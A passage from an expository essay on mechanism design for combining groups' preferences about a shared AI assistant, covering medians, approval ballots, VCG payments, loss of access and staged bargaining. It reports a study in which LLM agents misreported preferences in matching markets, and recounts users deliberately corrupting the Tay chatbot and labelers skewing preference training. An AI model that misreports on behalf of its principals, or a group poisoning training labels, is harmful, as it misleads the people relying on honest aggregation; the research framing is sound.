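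People also misreport their preferences when a central procedure matches applicants to schools or employers. Under deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to their favorite, and each employer provisionally keeps its best applicant. Those it rejects apply to their next choice, and nothing is final until the applications stop. Applicants can therefore rank a long shot first without losing their chance at a safer option, and no applicant can gain by submitting a false ranking. Even so, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites a review by Hakimov and Kesten reporting that only 30% to 70% of people rank truthfully under this procedure in experiments.

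A strategyproof rule removes the reason to lie, but a mediator who uses one can still receive many false reports from people who don't understand the rule or don't trust it.

### When an AI agent does the reporting

A group might let an AI agent report its preferences. Hoshino and colleagues tested how two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, behave in that role. Five agents each ranked five partners, such as employers or schools, and a matching procedure paired them up. The researchers ran each combination of procedure, model, story and set of preferences 100 times. Every agent knew all the others' preferences, which made lying as easy as possible.

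The agents lied most under the Boston procedure, which a school system once used. It works like deferred acceptance, except that every acceptance is immediately final. An applicant who ranks a long shot first may find their second choice already full, so ranking a safe option first can be better. The agents often did this, and usually ended up with a partner they liked at least as much.

The agents were much more honest under deferred acceptance and under a variant of it. The variant runs deferred acceptance, cancels applications that blocked somebody else without helping the applicant, and then runs deferred acceptance again. It gives applicants better matches on average but isn't strategyproof. The table compares the agents with people in similar markets, including ones where lying under the variant could benefit an applicant.

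| Share who reported truthfully | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance (strategyproof) | about 55% | 95% |
| Variant (not strategyproof) | about 70% | 87% |

The AI agents were more honest under the procedure that couldn't reward lying, as theory predicts, but people were more honest under the one that could. When agents lied under the procedure that could reward it, they often ended up with a worse partner, even in markets where a well-chosen lie would have helped. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rules or had understood them and chosen their lies badly.

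Agents also misreported more under complicated rules, even when honesty was the best policy. Gemini's agents reported truthfully only about 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a strategyproof procedure in which applicants swap priorities with each other. When agents took turns in a random order to pick their favorite remaining partner, 99% to 100% were truthful, compared with 40% to 60% of people in other experiments. Agents were also less truthful when the same problem was presented as a job market rather than as school or nursery admissions.

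Matching gives each participant a separate partner, and the agents submitted rankings without utility numbers, so the results apply only loosely to bargaining. They suggest that a mediator who uses the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule should expect more profitable lies from AI agents than from people. Hiding risk aversion, for instance, requires no knowledge of the other reports when the mediator accepts only concave utility functions. The agents also named matching procedures and their best strategies unprompted, so they could probably recall published advice on bargaining rules too. GPT-5.2 did this with its reasoning mode off, and a model that reasons before answering might avoid some of the lies that backfired.

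### Organized attempts

None of this evidence shows that an organized group has tried to sway the preference labels used to train an AI. The nearest case in Treiman and colleagues' 2023 paper is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to make racist, sexist and antisemitic remarks, and it went offline within 16 hours. These users acted together, at least loosely, but they supplied conversations, not labels. They also seem to have wanted to ruin the chatbot, while a group bargaining over an AI medical assistant would want it to keep working.

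The experiments with people don't show how groups would behave, because they tested individuals. Treiman and colleagues recruited people one at a time online, and Schneider and Krämer's participants each sat alone in a classroom. A group would have to agree on a false report and get its members to stick to it. With preference labels, this may take little organizing, because members only have to vote with the group's majority.

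## Limiting what groups can report

A group can't inflate its disagreement payoff if the mediator never asks for it. The mediator can counter most lies in the same way, by asking for less or ignoring part of the answer. But this also discards some true information, and a group can often get a similar result by lying about something the mediator still uses.

### Fixing the disagreement payoff

The mediator can set every group's disagreement payoff at 0, or calculate it from something it can check, such as the behavior of the version already in service. In the example with one group against four, A can then no longer triple its payoff by claiming a fallback of 0.5. But if A really has its own assistant worth 0.5 to it and the mediator uses 0, the Nash rule picks a setting of 0.2, and A is better off leaving. If the project needs A's funding, the other four groups then lose the shared assistant.

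A developer can also compute a baseline from the preferences people report and use it as a floor under each person's payoff. The developer then looks for the largest total payoff that keeps everyone at or above the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe several possible floors. One is what the person would get if the model picked between responses at random, and another is what they would get if it answered like a randomly drawn person. Using the highest floor that everyone can reach at once leads back to the egalitarian rule.

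Wojtowicz and colleagues tested payoff floors on the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot responses. Without floors, ordinary training, the random-person method and even maximizing the total payoff each left some people worse off than random answers would have. The floors prevented this but lowered the average payoff, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. Because a floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it, a group can still gain influence by appearing to be harmed.

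Fixing the disagreement payoff at 0 also lets groups claim that a policy is worse than no agreement. The mediator can block such claims by counting every negative report as 0. If A reports −1 for both the compromise and B's favorite in the three-option example and the mediator counts both as 0, the Nash rule tosses a coin between the two favorites, and A gets 0.5 instead of 0.75. But this also keeps A from reporting real harm. Suppose only the two favorites are available, and B's is really worth −3 to A. The coin toss gives A −1 on average, which is worse than no agreement.

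Neither measure prevents the lie about the compromise, and a higher fixed payoff can make it more profitable. Suppose the mediator sets each group's disagreement payoff at 0.5, the value of a coin toss between the two favorites. If A reports 0.45 for the compromise instead of 0.6, the Nash rule gives A 0.652, compared with 0.636 when the disagreement payoffs are 0. The same lie has a larger effect because the gains to be divided are smaller.

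### Putting reports on a common scale

Normalizing every report to run from 0 to 1 prevents groups from lying about scale. As seen with the egalitarian rule, it also gives them a reason to lie about their best payoff, unless the mediator can measure that payoff independently.

In AI training, a developer could instead cap the strength of each labeler's estimated preferences, but a cap isn't enough to prevent harmful lies. In the worst case from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one labeler gains 0.01 by lying, while the others lose nearly all the benefit they had. The lie stays within the cap and works because the others' preferences are weaker than the cap allows. Scaling every report to the same strength would prevent this lie, because the honest labelers would outvote the liar.

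The same scaling fails in the paper's two-labeler example, where labeler 1 gets response b chosen over response a by pretending to dislike the feature labeler 2 cares about. After scaling, labeler 1 appears to value b at 0.53 and a at 0. Labeler 2 values a at 0.5 and b at 0, so a developer who maximizes the sum still picks b.

Normalizing also removes differences in how much groups have at stake, so low-income students who need to hear about Pell Grants would count the same as students who find the subject mildly boring.

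### Accepting only some utility curves

If a mediator accepts only concave utility functions, groups can't make demands by pretending to be risk-seeking. They can still hide their risk aversion, and when everybody knows how they rank the settings, their best false report is a linear utility function. The mediator might as well assume linear utility and not ask. In the one-setting example, all three rules then pick 1/2, so an honest A gets the setting that it would otherwise get only by lying. B does worse than it would if A honestly reported its caution, but no worse than if A lied.

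Groups now gain nothing by lying about their attitude to risk, but the outcome depends on the mediator's choice of scale. If the mediator numbers the settings by x² and assumes that utilities are straight lines on that scale, the result is x = 0.707 instead of 0.5. If the assistant has several settings, groups can still lie about which ones matter most to them. When groups divide goods, the equilibrium results for straight-line reports are somewhat reassuring, because the lies can lead to the same division as a market. This reassurance doesn't extend to groups that bargain only over behavior, because they have nothing to trade.

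Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much straight-line utilities leave out by comparing them with curved ones on four datasets of human choices. A curve can show, for example, that each extra year of life matters less than the one before. Curves clearly predicted choices better only for kidney allocation, where they helped with 56 of 77 people. For trolley problems, they helped with 1 of 200, partly because each person gave few answers. For a developer who maximizes the sum of payoffs, treating curved utilities as straight reduced that sum by 0.9% to 4.0% across the four datasets. Curvature can matter more under a bargaining rule. In the one-setting example, ignoring it moves the Nash setting from 1/3 to 1/2.

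### Approval ballots

With an approval ballot, a group can't lie about its scale, its risk attitude or the exact value of anything, because it reports none of them. If its preferences really are yes-or-no, the Nash rule has an incentive ratio of 2.

The three-option example shows what goes wrong when preferences are not simply yes or no. A values the compromise at 0.6 but can only approve or reject it. If both groups approve the compromise along with their favorites, the Nash rule picks it and each gets 0.6. If A approves only its own favorite while B approves both its favorite and the compromise, the rule gives A's favorite half of the probability and, if it breaks ties evenly, splits the other half between the two policies B approved.

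| | B approves the compromise | B approves only its favorite |
|---|---|---|
| A approves the compromise | A 0.6, B 0.6 | A 0.4, B 0.65 |
| A approves only its favorite | A 0.65, B 0.4 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |

Each group does better by leaving out the compromise, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 0.5, though both would prefer 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither group has told an outright lie, because the ballot sets no threshold for how good a policy must be to deserve a yes.

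### Excluding groups from behavior they rejected

A group that leaves an acceptable policy off its ballot expects to benefit from that policy anyway if others support it. The mediator can remove this benefit by barring each group from using any policy it left off its ballot. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, call a rule "excludable strategyproof" if no group can gain by lying under this ban.

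In one example, there are three groups and three policies. Group 1 likes X and Y, group 2 likes only Y, and group 3 likes only Z. If all groups report honestly, the egalitarian rule gives Y and Z half each, so every group gets 0.5. If group 1 claims to like only X, the rule gives each policy a third. Group 1 benefits from both X and Y, so its payoff rises to 0.667. Under exclusion, it can use only X, the one policy it reported liking, so its payoff falls to 0.333.

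They prove that the egalitarian rule passes this test for yes-or-no preferences. A group can lie by leaving out a policy it likes or by adding one it doesn't. If it leaves one out, exclusion limits it to the payoff implied by its report, and under the egalitarian rule that payoff never falls when a group approves more policies. Approving everything it likes is therefore at least as good. If the group adds a policy it dislikes, it appears better served than it is, which weakens the case for choosing the policies it likes. Combining the two lies doesn't help either.

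Under the ban, the group that quadrupled its payoff by lying in the ten-policy example from Aziz, Lederer and Vollen could get no more than the 0.25 it gets by being honest. The Nash rule fails the test even with exclusion.

Exclusion also helps with the compromise, although the theorem covers only yes-or-no preferences. If A leaves the compromise off its ballot while B approves it, A can use only its own favorite, and only half of the time. A then gets 0.5, less than the 0.6 it gets by approving the compromise, so it is now stable for both groups to approve it. It is also stable for both to leave it out, so each group still needs some reason to expect the other to cooperate.

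The egalitarian rule also ignores how many groups want something, so it treats nine groups with identical ballots the same as one. This is a serious defect if the nine are large hospitals and the tenth is a small clinic, but it means that a group gains nothing by registering as several.

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin give club meetings and cable television as examples where exclusion is possible, and over-the-air broadcasts as one where it isn't. A shared AI could fall into either category. Exclusion is feasible if the provider runs the model on its own servers, knows which group each account belongs to, and mixes policies across conversations or days. The provider then refuses to serve a group whenever the policy in use is one that the group rejected.

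Withholding part of a group's access to deter misreporting isn't feasible if the developer makes one random draw before release, because the group would lose either everything or nothing. It also fails if groups can download the model or borrow each other's accounts. And it does little when a group cares about what the assistant tells other people. For example, an advocacy group that wants the assistant to discourage gambling would benefit from that behavior even if it couldn't log in.

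A provider that can tell the groups apart could often give each one its own version, leaving little to bargain over. Exclusion makes most sense when something prevents this, such as the cost of testing and maintaining several versions. Even then, exclusion wastes service that would have cost little to provide, as do other designs that use loss of access in place of payments.

### Taking the median

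When the dispute is about a single setting, the mediator can ask each group only for its favorite value and pick the median. Suppose three groups want 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the median is 0.4. The group that wants 0.9 can't raise the median by reporting 1, because its report is already above it. It can only lower the median, by reporting less than 0.4, which would make the result worse for it. Likewise, the group that wants 0.2 can only raise the median. If the mediator averaged the reports instead, both groups would exaggerate.

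The argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each group has one favorite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. How steeply a group's payoff falls doesn't matter, so a group gains nothing by lying about its attitude to risk or the scale of its payoffs.

A plain median can ignore a minority completely. If one group reports 1 and four report 0, the median is 0. Hervé Moulin found in 1980 that the mediator can add fixed "phantom" reports without losing truthfulness. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) restates his theorem for one setting between 0 and 1. A rule that treats all groups alike and changes continuously with their reports is truthful exactly when it takes the median of the n reports and n + 1 phantoms.

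In the five-group example, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the mediator spaces the phantoms evenly, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the median of all eleven numbers is 0.2. The Nash rule also gives 0.2 from honest straight-line reports, but A could raise the Nash result by inflating its fallback. Freeman and colleagues prove that evenly spaced phantoms give the only truthful rule of this kind that is also proportional, meaning that if every group wants 0 or 1, the setting equals the share of groups that want 1.

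A phantom report can produce the compromise in the three-option example. The mediator orders the policies with the compromise in the middle and adds one phantom report for it. The median of the three reports is then the compromise, so each group gets 0.6, and neither can gain by lying. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which covers rules that must work for every possible ranking, because the mediator already knows that neither group ranks the compromise last. But the mediator doesn't know how much the groups value the compromise, and would pick it even if both valued it at 0.1 and would rather toss a coin.

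Medians also ignore expertise. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who answer factual questions, such as whether a road is congested. They prove that the median keeps losing accuracy compared with the best worker, even if everyone is honest, because it never gives that worker's answers full weight. Their method later checks the answers against traffic sensors and gives accurate workers more weight, so workers do best by answering honestly. A mediator could use it for factual disputes about an assistant, but not for disputes over preferences, which sensors can't check.

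### Several settings at once

If an assistant has several independent settings, the mediator can take a separate median for each, as long as a group's favorite value for one doesn't depend on the others. The method fails when the settings are shares that must add up to 1. Suppose there are three policies, and each of three groups wants a different one used in every conversation. Each policy gets reports of 1, 0 and 0, so each median is 0 and the shares add up to 0 instead of 1.

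Freeman and colleagues solve this by moving the phantoms upward together until the medians add up to 1, which in this case gives each policy a third. They prove that the method is truthful if a group judges a result by adding up how far each share is from the one it wants. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022), this guarantee fails for single-peaked preferences in general. Efficiency is also a problem, because *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) cites a proof that no rule for dividing a budget can be truthful, efficient and proportional all at once.

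With preference labels, a developer can limit reports more simply by holding a separate vote on each pair of responses and recording only which one each labeler prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that labelers then have no reason to lie, provided that an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to win. The method removes the incentive to exaggerate that ordinary training gives labelers whose answers vary. However, a labeler who cares deeply about a question counts the same as one who barely cares.

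### A median over reward models

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* bases a training method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, on the same idea. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of rewards that best fits the labels. The method assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as brevity and caution.

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons.
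2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate. The range shrinks as the labeler makes more comparisons.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, one set per labeler, take the median weight on each feature. This produces a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these medians gives it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

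The important assumption is that the average feature levels that policies can reach form a box, so the developer can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature to the top of its range if its median weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative, and each labeler in effect votes "up" or "down" on each feature.

Suppose brevity and caution can each range from −1 to 1, and three labelers have these weights.

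| | Brevity | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Labeler 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Labeler 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | −1 |

The median rule sets both features to 1. Labeler 3 strongly dislikes the extra caution, but claiming a weight of −400 wouldn't change the median. Under the sum rule, caution would be −1, and labeler 1 could reverse that by claiming a weight of 3 on caution instead of 1. The median rule prevents this kind of exaggeration from working, but it also ignores how strongly labeler 3 feels, so its total payoff is 2, compared with 4 for the best policy.

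If the developer knew every labeler's reported weights exactly, no labeler could gain by lying. In practice, estimation errors can put a weight on the wrong side of zero, and a labeler may gain by allowing for this. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is at most a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, k the number of labelers and n the number of comparisons each one makes. The factor κ measures how well those comparisons cover all the policies the AI might follow. It depends on which pairs the developer shows, so labelers can't influence it. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the limit.

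The average payoff falls short of the best possible by at most

C₁ √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C₂ k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as more labelers take part and is the cost of using a median instead of an average. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers, so doubling k requires about four times as many comparisons from each labeler to keep it the same.

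The first term is too optimistic in general. The proof assumes that the median of many labelers' weights is close to their average, which is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically. But if 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4, the average is −1 and the median stays at 1 however many labelers there are. The bound is also of little use when only five hospitals take part, because k is then small. The box assumption rules out many real conflicts, since an answer can't be both longer and shorter. The paper's own example with responses a and b violates this assumption, because mixing two responses gives a line, not a box.

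### The price of removing every lie

The same paper proves that, without an assumption like the box, any strictly strategyproof training method, no matter how much data it uses, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best total payoff, where k is the number of labelers.

In the proof, k labelers each have a different favorite worth 1 to them. They all value the same second choice at almost 1 and everything else at nearly 0, so the second choice has a total payoff of almost k. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof rule can only be a mix of procedures that each either follow one labeler or choose between two fixed options. Following one labeler selects that labeler's favorite, which has a total payoff of about 1. Choosing between two fixed options almost always misses the shared second choice if enough options could be that second choice.

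The simplest truthful rule picks a group at random and adopts its favorite policy. A group's report matters only if that group is picked, and then reporting honestly gets it its favorite. In the three-option example, this gives each group an expected value of 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the loss grows with the number of groups and the quality of the compromise. If five groups have different favorites, each worth 1 to its own group and 0 to the others, and all value a compromise at 0.9, the random draw gives each group an expected value of 0.2.

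Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the developer can replace the draw with a single model that varies its answers and still give each person the same average payoff, or come as close to it as the developer likes. The developer must fix each person's chance of selection before seeing any reports. In the paper's data, when people's choices were highly consistent, payoffs varied less across people under this method than under the others compared.

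A variant called random priority can find some compromises. The mediator puts the groups in random order, and the first group narrows the choice to the policies it approves. Each later group narrows it further if it approves any of those left. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that no group with yes-or-no preferences gains by misreporting under this rule. The same is true of the conditional utilitarian rule, and random priority never achieves a higher total payoff than that rule. In one example with six groups, each group's payoff is 0.44 under random priority and 0.5 under the conditional utilitarian rule.

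| Design | Lie it removes | Information it loses | Lie that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disagreement payoffs | Inflated fallback | Which groups have a real alternative | Claiming that a policy is worse than no agreement |
| Negative payoffs counted as 0 | Claiming that a policy is worse than no agreement | Real harm | Value of the compromise |
| Normalized scales | Shrinking or inflating all numbers | How much each group has at stake | Best payoff, value of the compromise |
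| Concave utilities only | Posing as a gambler | Real taste for gambles | Hiding risk aversion |
| Straight-line utilities only | Risk attitude | All differences in risk attitude | Which settings matter most |
| Approval ballots with the Nash rule | Scale, risk attitude, exact values | Strength of preference | Leaving out acceptable policies |
| Approval ballots with the egalitarian rule and exclusion | Leaving out acceptable policies | Strength of preference, number of supporters | Using another group's account |
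| Median of favorite settings | Exaggeration on one setting | Everything except the favorite | Lies about settings that depend on each other |
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Most exaggeration through labels | Strength of minority preferences | Small lies that exploit estimation error |
| Random choice of a group | Every lie about preferences | Value of every compromise | Registering as several groups |

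## Payments, loss of access and procedures in stages

A mediator that expects false reports can still let groups describe their preferences in full if it removes the incentive to lie. A group might have to pay for the effect its report has on the others, or lose part of its access to the assistant. The mediator can also replace reports with a sequence of offers.

### Paying for the effect on others

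The best-known payment scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), which three economists developed in papers published between 1961 and 1973. Each group reports how much money each policy is worth to it, and the mediator picks the policy with the largest total reported value. Each group then pays the amount by which its participation reduced the total value for the other groups.

Suppose a value of 1 in the three-option example means $1 million. The compromise is worth $600,000 to each group, and its $1.2 million total is more than the $1 million total of either favorite. Without A, the mediator would have picked B's favorite, which is worth $1 million to B. B gets only $600,000 from the compromise, so A pays the $400,000 difference. B pays the same amount for the same reason, and each group gains $200,000 after paying.

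B's report sets the price of each policy for A, so A's own report affects only which policy it gets. The compromise costs A $400,000, A's own favorite costs it $1 million, and B's favorite costs it nothing. A gains most from the compromise, $200,000, and gets it by reporting honestly. If A claims that its favorite is worth $2 million, it gets its favorite but gains nothing, because it pays everything that the policy is worth to it. If A claims that the compromise is worth only $450,000, nothing changes. If it claims less than $400,000, it loses the compromise and the $200,000 gain.

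A group's payoff after paying generally equals the total value to all the groups minus an amount the group can't influence. The mediator maximizes that total, and can only do so correctly if the group reports its preferences honestly.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to language models. In its setting, a company trains one model for several groups that share the cost, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialties. Training maximizes the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by their size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group that places some value on every response, but not equal value, can always gain by understating its value for the response it likes least. Each group therefore pays according to the VCG formula, with the penalty counted among the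 losses to others. The payments also remove a group's incentive to exaggerate its size.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, an open-weight model, with one simulated group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. A group got more of what it wanted by overstating its size or by reporting lower scores for what the other group liked. With the payments, honesty gave the highest payoff in every setting. The researchers picked the best from a fixed set of blended models instead of retraining the model for each report, and they considered only these two kinds of lie.

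Calculating the payments takes a lot of compute, because the company has to know which model it would have trained without each group. With ten groups, it needs ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest reusing the intermediate versions saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but no longer guarantees that honesty is best. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the company may then owe money to a group. They also prove that for common training objectives, any other payment rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy differs from theirs only by an amount that the paying group can't influence. So a scheme that uses less compute can't keep the full guarantee by using a different kind of price.

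Another weakness of VCG is that it requires the mediator to find the best policy exactly. If the mediator only gets close, a group may gain from a lie that steers the search to a better policy. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, avoid this problem in a system where advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's replies. The system generates candidate replies and draws one at random, with better odds for replies that the advertisers value highly and that are likely under the platform's own model. It calculates payments from those odds instead of from an ideal optimum, so honesty is a dominant strategy however few candidates there are. In tests with two advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated optimum.

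They also point out that an advertiser who stays out of the auction may face a reply that others have shaped against it, whereas a bidder who skips an auction for a painting loses nothing. In this setting, no payment rule can keep honest reporting a dominant strategy, approach the best outcome and also guarantee every participant a payoff of at least zero. A hospital that disagrees with the others about a shared assistant is in the same position as the advertiser.

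Both schemes need values in money, but developers mostly have preference labels. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate the values from comparisons. They choose informative pairs of options, ask each participant to compare them, fit a Bradley–Terry model and apply VCG to the estimated values. With high probability, the most a participant can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons. Pessimistic Median of MLEs has the same rate.

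Their case study is about households that shift their electricity use, and applying the method to an AI's responses would be harder. The method assumes that the mediator knows how consistently each participant answers, because that determines how many dollars a 62% preference represents. A mediator could estimate this by attaching payments to some of the comparisons and seeing how much money changes a person's choice.

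None of these schemes stops groups from lying together. Suppose two clinics each value policy X at $300,000, and a hospital values policy Y at $1 million. With honest reports, Y wins. If each clinic claims that X is worth $2 million to it, X wins and neither clinic pays anything, because X would still have won if either one had been absent. A single clinic could do the same by registering as two clinics.

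### Whether money should decide

One objection to payments is that they measure how much a group cares by how much it can spend. Suppose A is ten times as rich as B and reports $10 million for its favorite and $6 million for the compromise, while B reports $1 million for its own favorite and $600,000 for the compromise. A's favorite now beats the compromise, $10 million to $6.6 million. A pays $1 million, the amount B loses, but the money goes to the developer, because B would have a reason to exaggerate its loss if it received the payment.

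Börgers and Postl (2009) rule out payments in *Efficient Compromising*, noting that spouses rarely pay each other to settle a disagreement and that voters don't attach money to their ballots. Soumalias and colleagues recommend their mechanism only where charging money is reasonable.

I think the objection is strong when the dispute is about values and the groups are unequal, but it proves less than it seems to.

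The case against payments is weaker when the groups are similar and already share the bill, as with the hospitals in one city. Banning payments also doesn't stop wealth from affecting the result. In the example with one group against four, a group rich enough to build its own assistant raised the Nash setting from 0.2 to 0.6 without paying the others.

A mediator can also correct for wealth by counting each of B's dollars as ten. The compromise then wins by $12 million to $10 million, and honest reporting remains a dominant strategy as long as the mediator sets the weights without looking at the reports. But the mediator has to know how rich each group is, and groups have a reason to look poor. Handing out equal amounts of play money doesn't work as simply, because a group with no other use for its tokens doesn't mind paying them, so the price no longer discourages exaggeration.

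### Losing access instead of paying

Time with the assistant is valuable to every group, so a mediator can charge for influence in lost access. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, developed the idea for dividing goods that each person uses alone. They calculate the Nash division, give each person only a fraction of their share and throw the rest away. The method can be adapted to a shared assistant if the provider can turn groups away:

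1. Apply the Nash rule to the reports.
2. For each group, multiply together the payoffs that all the other groups get from the chosen policy.
3. Divide by the largest product those other groups could have had without it.
4. Give the group access with that probability, for example on that share of days.

Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy. A group's expected payoff is its true payoff times the product of the other groups' payoffs, divided by a number the group can't affect. If the group reports honestly, the Nash rule maximizes this expected payoff.

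In the five-group example, A wants a setting of 1 and the other four want 0. With honest reports, the setting is 0.2 and each of the four gets 0.8. The product of their payoffs is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and without A it would have been 1. A therefore has access 41% of the time, the ratio of the two products, and its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.082. If A claims a disagreement payoff of 0.5, the setting rises to 0.6, but the others' product falls to 0.4⁴, or 0.026, and A's expected payoff drops to 0.6 × 0.026 = 0.015. Without the loss of access, the same lie would have tripled A's payoff from 0.2 to 0.6.

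The waste is large and falls mostly on A, which loses 59% of its access to an assistant that would cost the provider little to offer, while each of the other four keeps 97%. Cole and colleagues prove that with n equal participants, everyone keeps at least (1 + 1/(n − 1))^−(n − 1) of their Nash payoff. That is 50% for two participants and 41% for five, and it never falls below 1/e, about 37%. The proof also holds for a shared policy, and a group alone against all the others gets exactly this minimum.

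For privately used goods, they also prove that no truthful rule can guarantee everybody more than (n + 1)/(2n) of their Nash payoff, which is 75% for two people and 60% for five. So some of the waste is unavoidable for these goods, though perhaps not all of it.

The groups' losses depend on whether any one of them changes the outcome. The table shows each group's payoff from honest reports in the three-option example and in the earlier case of five groups with different favorites and a compromise they all value at 0.9.

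| Procedure | Two groups, compromise worth 0.6 | Five groups, compromise worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash rule, if everyone is honest anyway | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Random choice of a group | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| VCG, after payments | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Nash rule with loss of access | 0.36 | 0.9 |

With two groups, each one's presence leaves the other 0.4 worse off, and losing access is worse for both than a coin toss. With five groups, any four would choose the compromise without the fifth, so no group pays or loses access.

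The similarity to VCG arises because maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms. Cole and colleagues show that the lost share is a VCG payment on the logarithmic scale. Sun and colleagues found that their own method works only for objectives that are sums, which excludes the Nash and egalitarian objectives. Taking logarithms gets around this limit for the Nash objective by turning it into a sum, but not for the egalitarian one. A group's units also cancel out, so a rich group has no advantage over a poor one.

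Loss of access even makes it safe to ask groups about their fallbacks, as long as a group that loses access still has its fallback. This is consistent with Van Damme and Lang's theorem, under which a mediator must either ignore unverified fallbacks or let some talks fail. Turning a group away on some days is a partial failure of the talks, so the procedure isn't efficient.

The procedure also assumes that access on 41% of days is worth 41% of full access, but a hospital that can't rely on its assistant may lose much more than 59% of the value. Cole and colleagues can adjust for this if the mediator knows how value falls with access. A harder problem is that once the reports are in, everybody would be at least as well off if the provider restored A's full access. If the groups expect the provider to do that, they have no reason to report honestly.

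### Offers in stages

In some procedures, the groups make offers under fixed rules, and the mediator doesn't need to know or calculate any preferences. The rules are designed so that groups who think ahead reach the outcome a bargaining rule would have produced from honest reports.

Moulin (1984), in *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, built such a game around an auction:

1. Each group names a probability. The group with the higher number, p, proposes a policy.
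2. The other group accepts or refuses.
3. If it refuses, it may make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with probability p. Otherwise the talks fail.

In the one-setting example, A's utility is √x and B's is 1 − x. If A wins the auction with p = 0.5, B can refuse and have a 50% chance of getting its best payoff of 1. A has to offer B at least 0.5, so it proposes a setting of 0.5 and gets 0.707. B would rather have been the proposer, so it should have bid more. If the winning bid is 0.7, the proposer has to give the other side 0.7 and keeps less than that, so it should have bid less. The bids settle at 0.618, where proposing and responding are equally good. The setting is then 0.382, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

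Howard (1992), in *A social choice rule and its implementation in perfect equilibrium*, found a game that leads to the Nash outcome:

1. A names a policy y.
2. B names a policy x and a probability p.
3. The talks fail with probability 1 − p.
4. If they survive, A chooses between x for certain and a gamble that gives y with probability p and no agreement otherwise.

Suppose A is greedy and names a setting of 0.5. B could agree by naming 0.5 and p = 1, for a payoff of 0.5. But B does better by naming a setting of 1/3 and p = 0.816. At that probability, A finds 1/3 just as good as the gamble on 0.5, so it accepts 1/3 if the talks don't break down. B's expected payoff is 0.544, and A's is 0.471. If A instead names 1/3, B agrees with p = 1 and A gets 0.577. If A names a lower setting, B agrees and A gets less. A's best opening is therefore 1/3, the Nash setting.

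The stages are necessary. According to Haake and Trockel (2007), Howard argued that no game can produce the Nash outcome as an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because the rule fails a condition called Maskin monotonicity. This condition requires a rule that picks an outcome to keep picking it after preferences change, as long as no alternative has risen relative to that outcome in any group's ranking.

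The one-setting example shows the failure. The Nash rule picks 1/2 if A is risk-neutral but 1/3 if A is cautious. A cautious A ranks the settings the same way and likes gambles less, so nothing has become more attractive compared with a certain 1/2. In a single-round game, any choice that kept a risk-neutral A at 1/2 would therefore also keep a cautious A there. Haake and Trockel propose defining the goal differently to avoid the problem.

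These games work only if the groups know each other's preferences. In Howard's game, B has to know A's utility function to work out p. If B wrongly believes that A is risk-neutral, A can name 1/2, and B will see no better reply than to agree. A then gets 0.707, the same as it gained by hiding its risk aversion in a written report. The procedure protects B only against lies that B can already detect. That may be enough for two hospitals that have worked together for years, but not for communities of users who know little about each other.

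### Honesty when values are private

When groups don't know each other's preferences, a mediator can aim for a weaker incentive to be honest. Telling the truth is then a group's best choice on average, given what it believes about the others and provided that they are honest too, but not necessarily its best choice whatever the others report.

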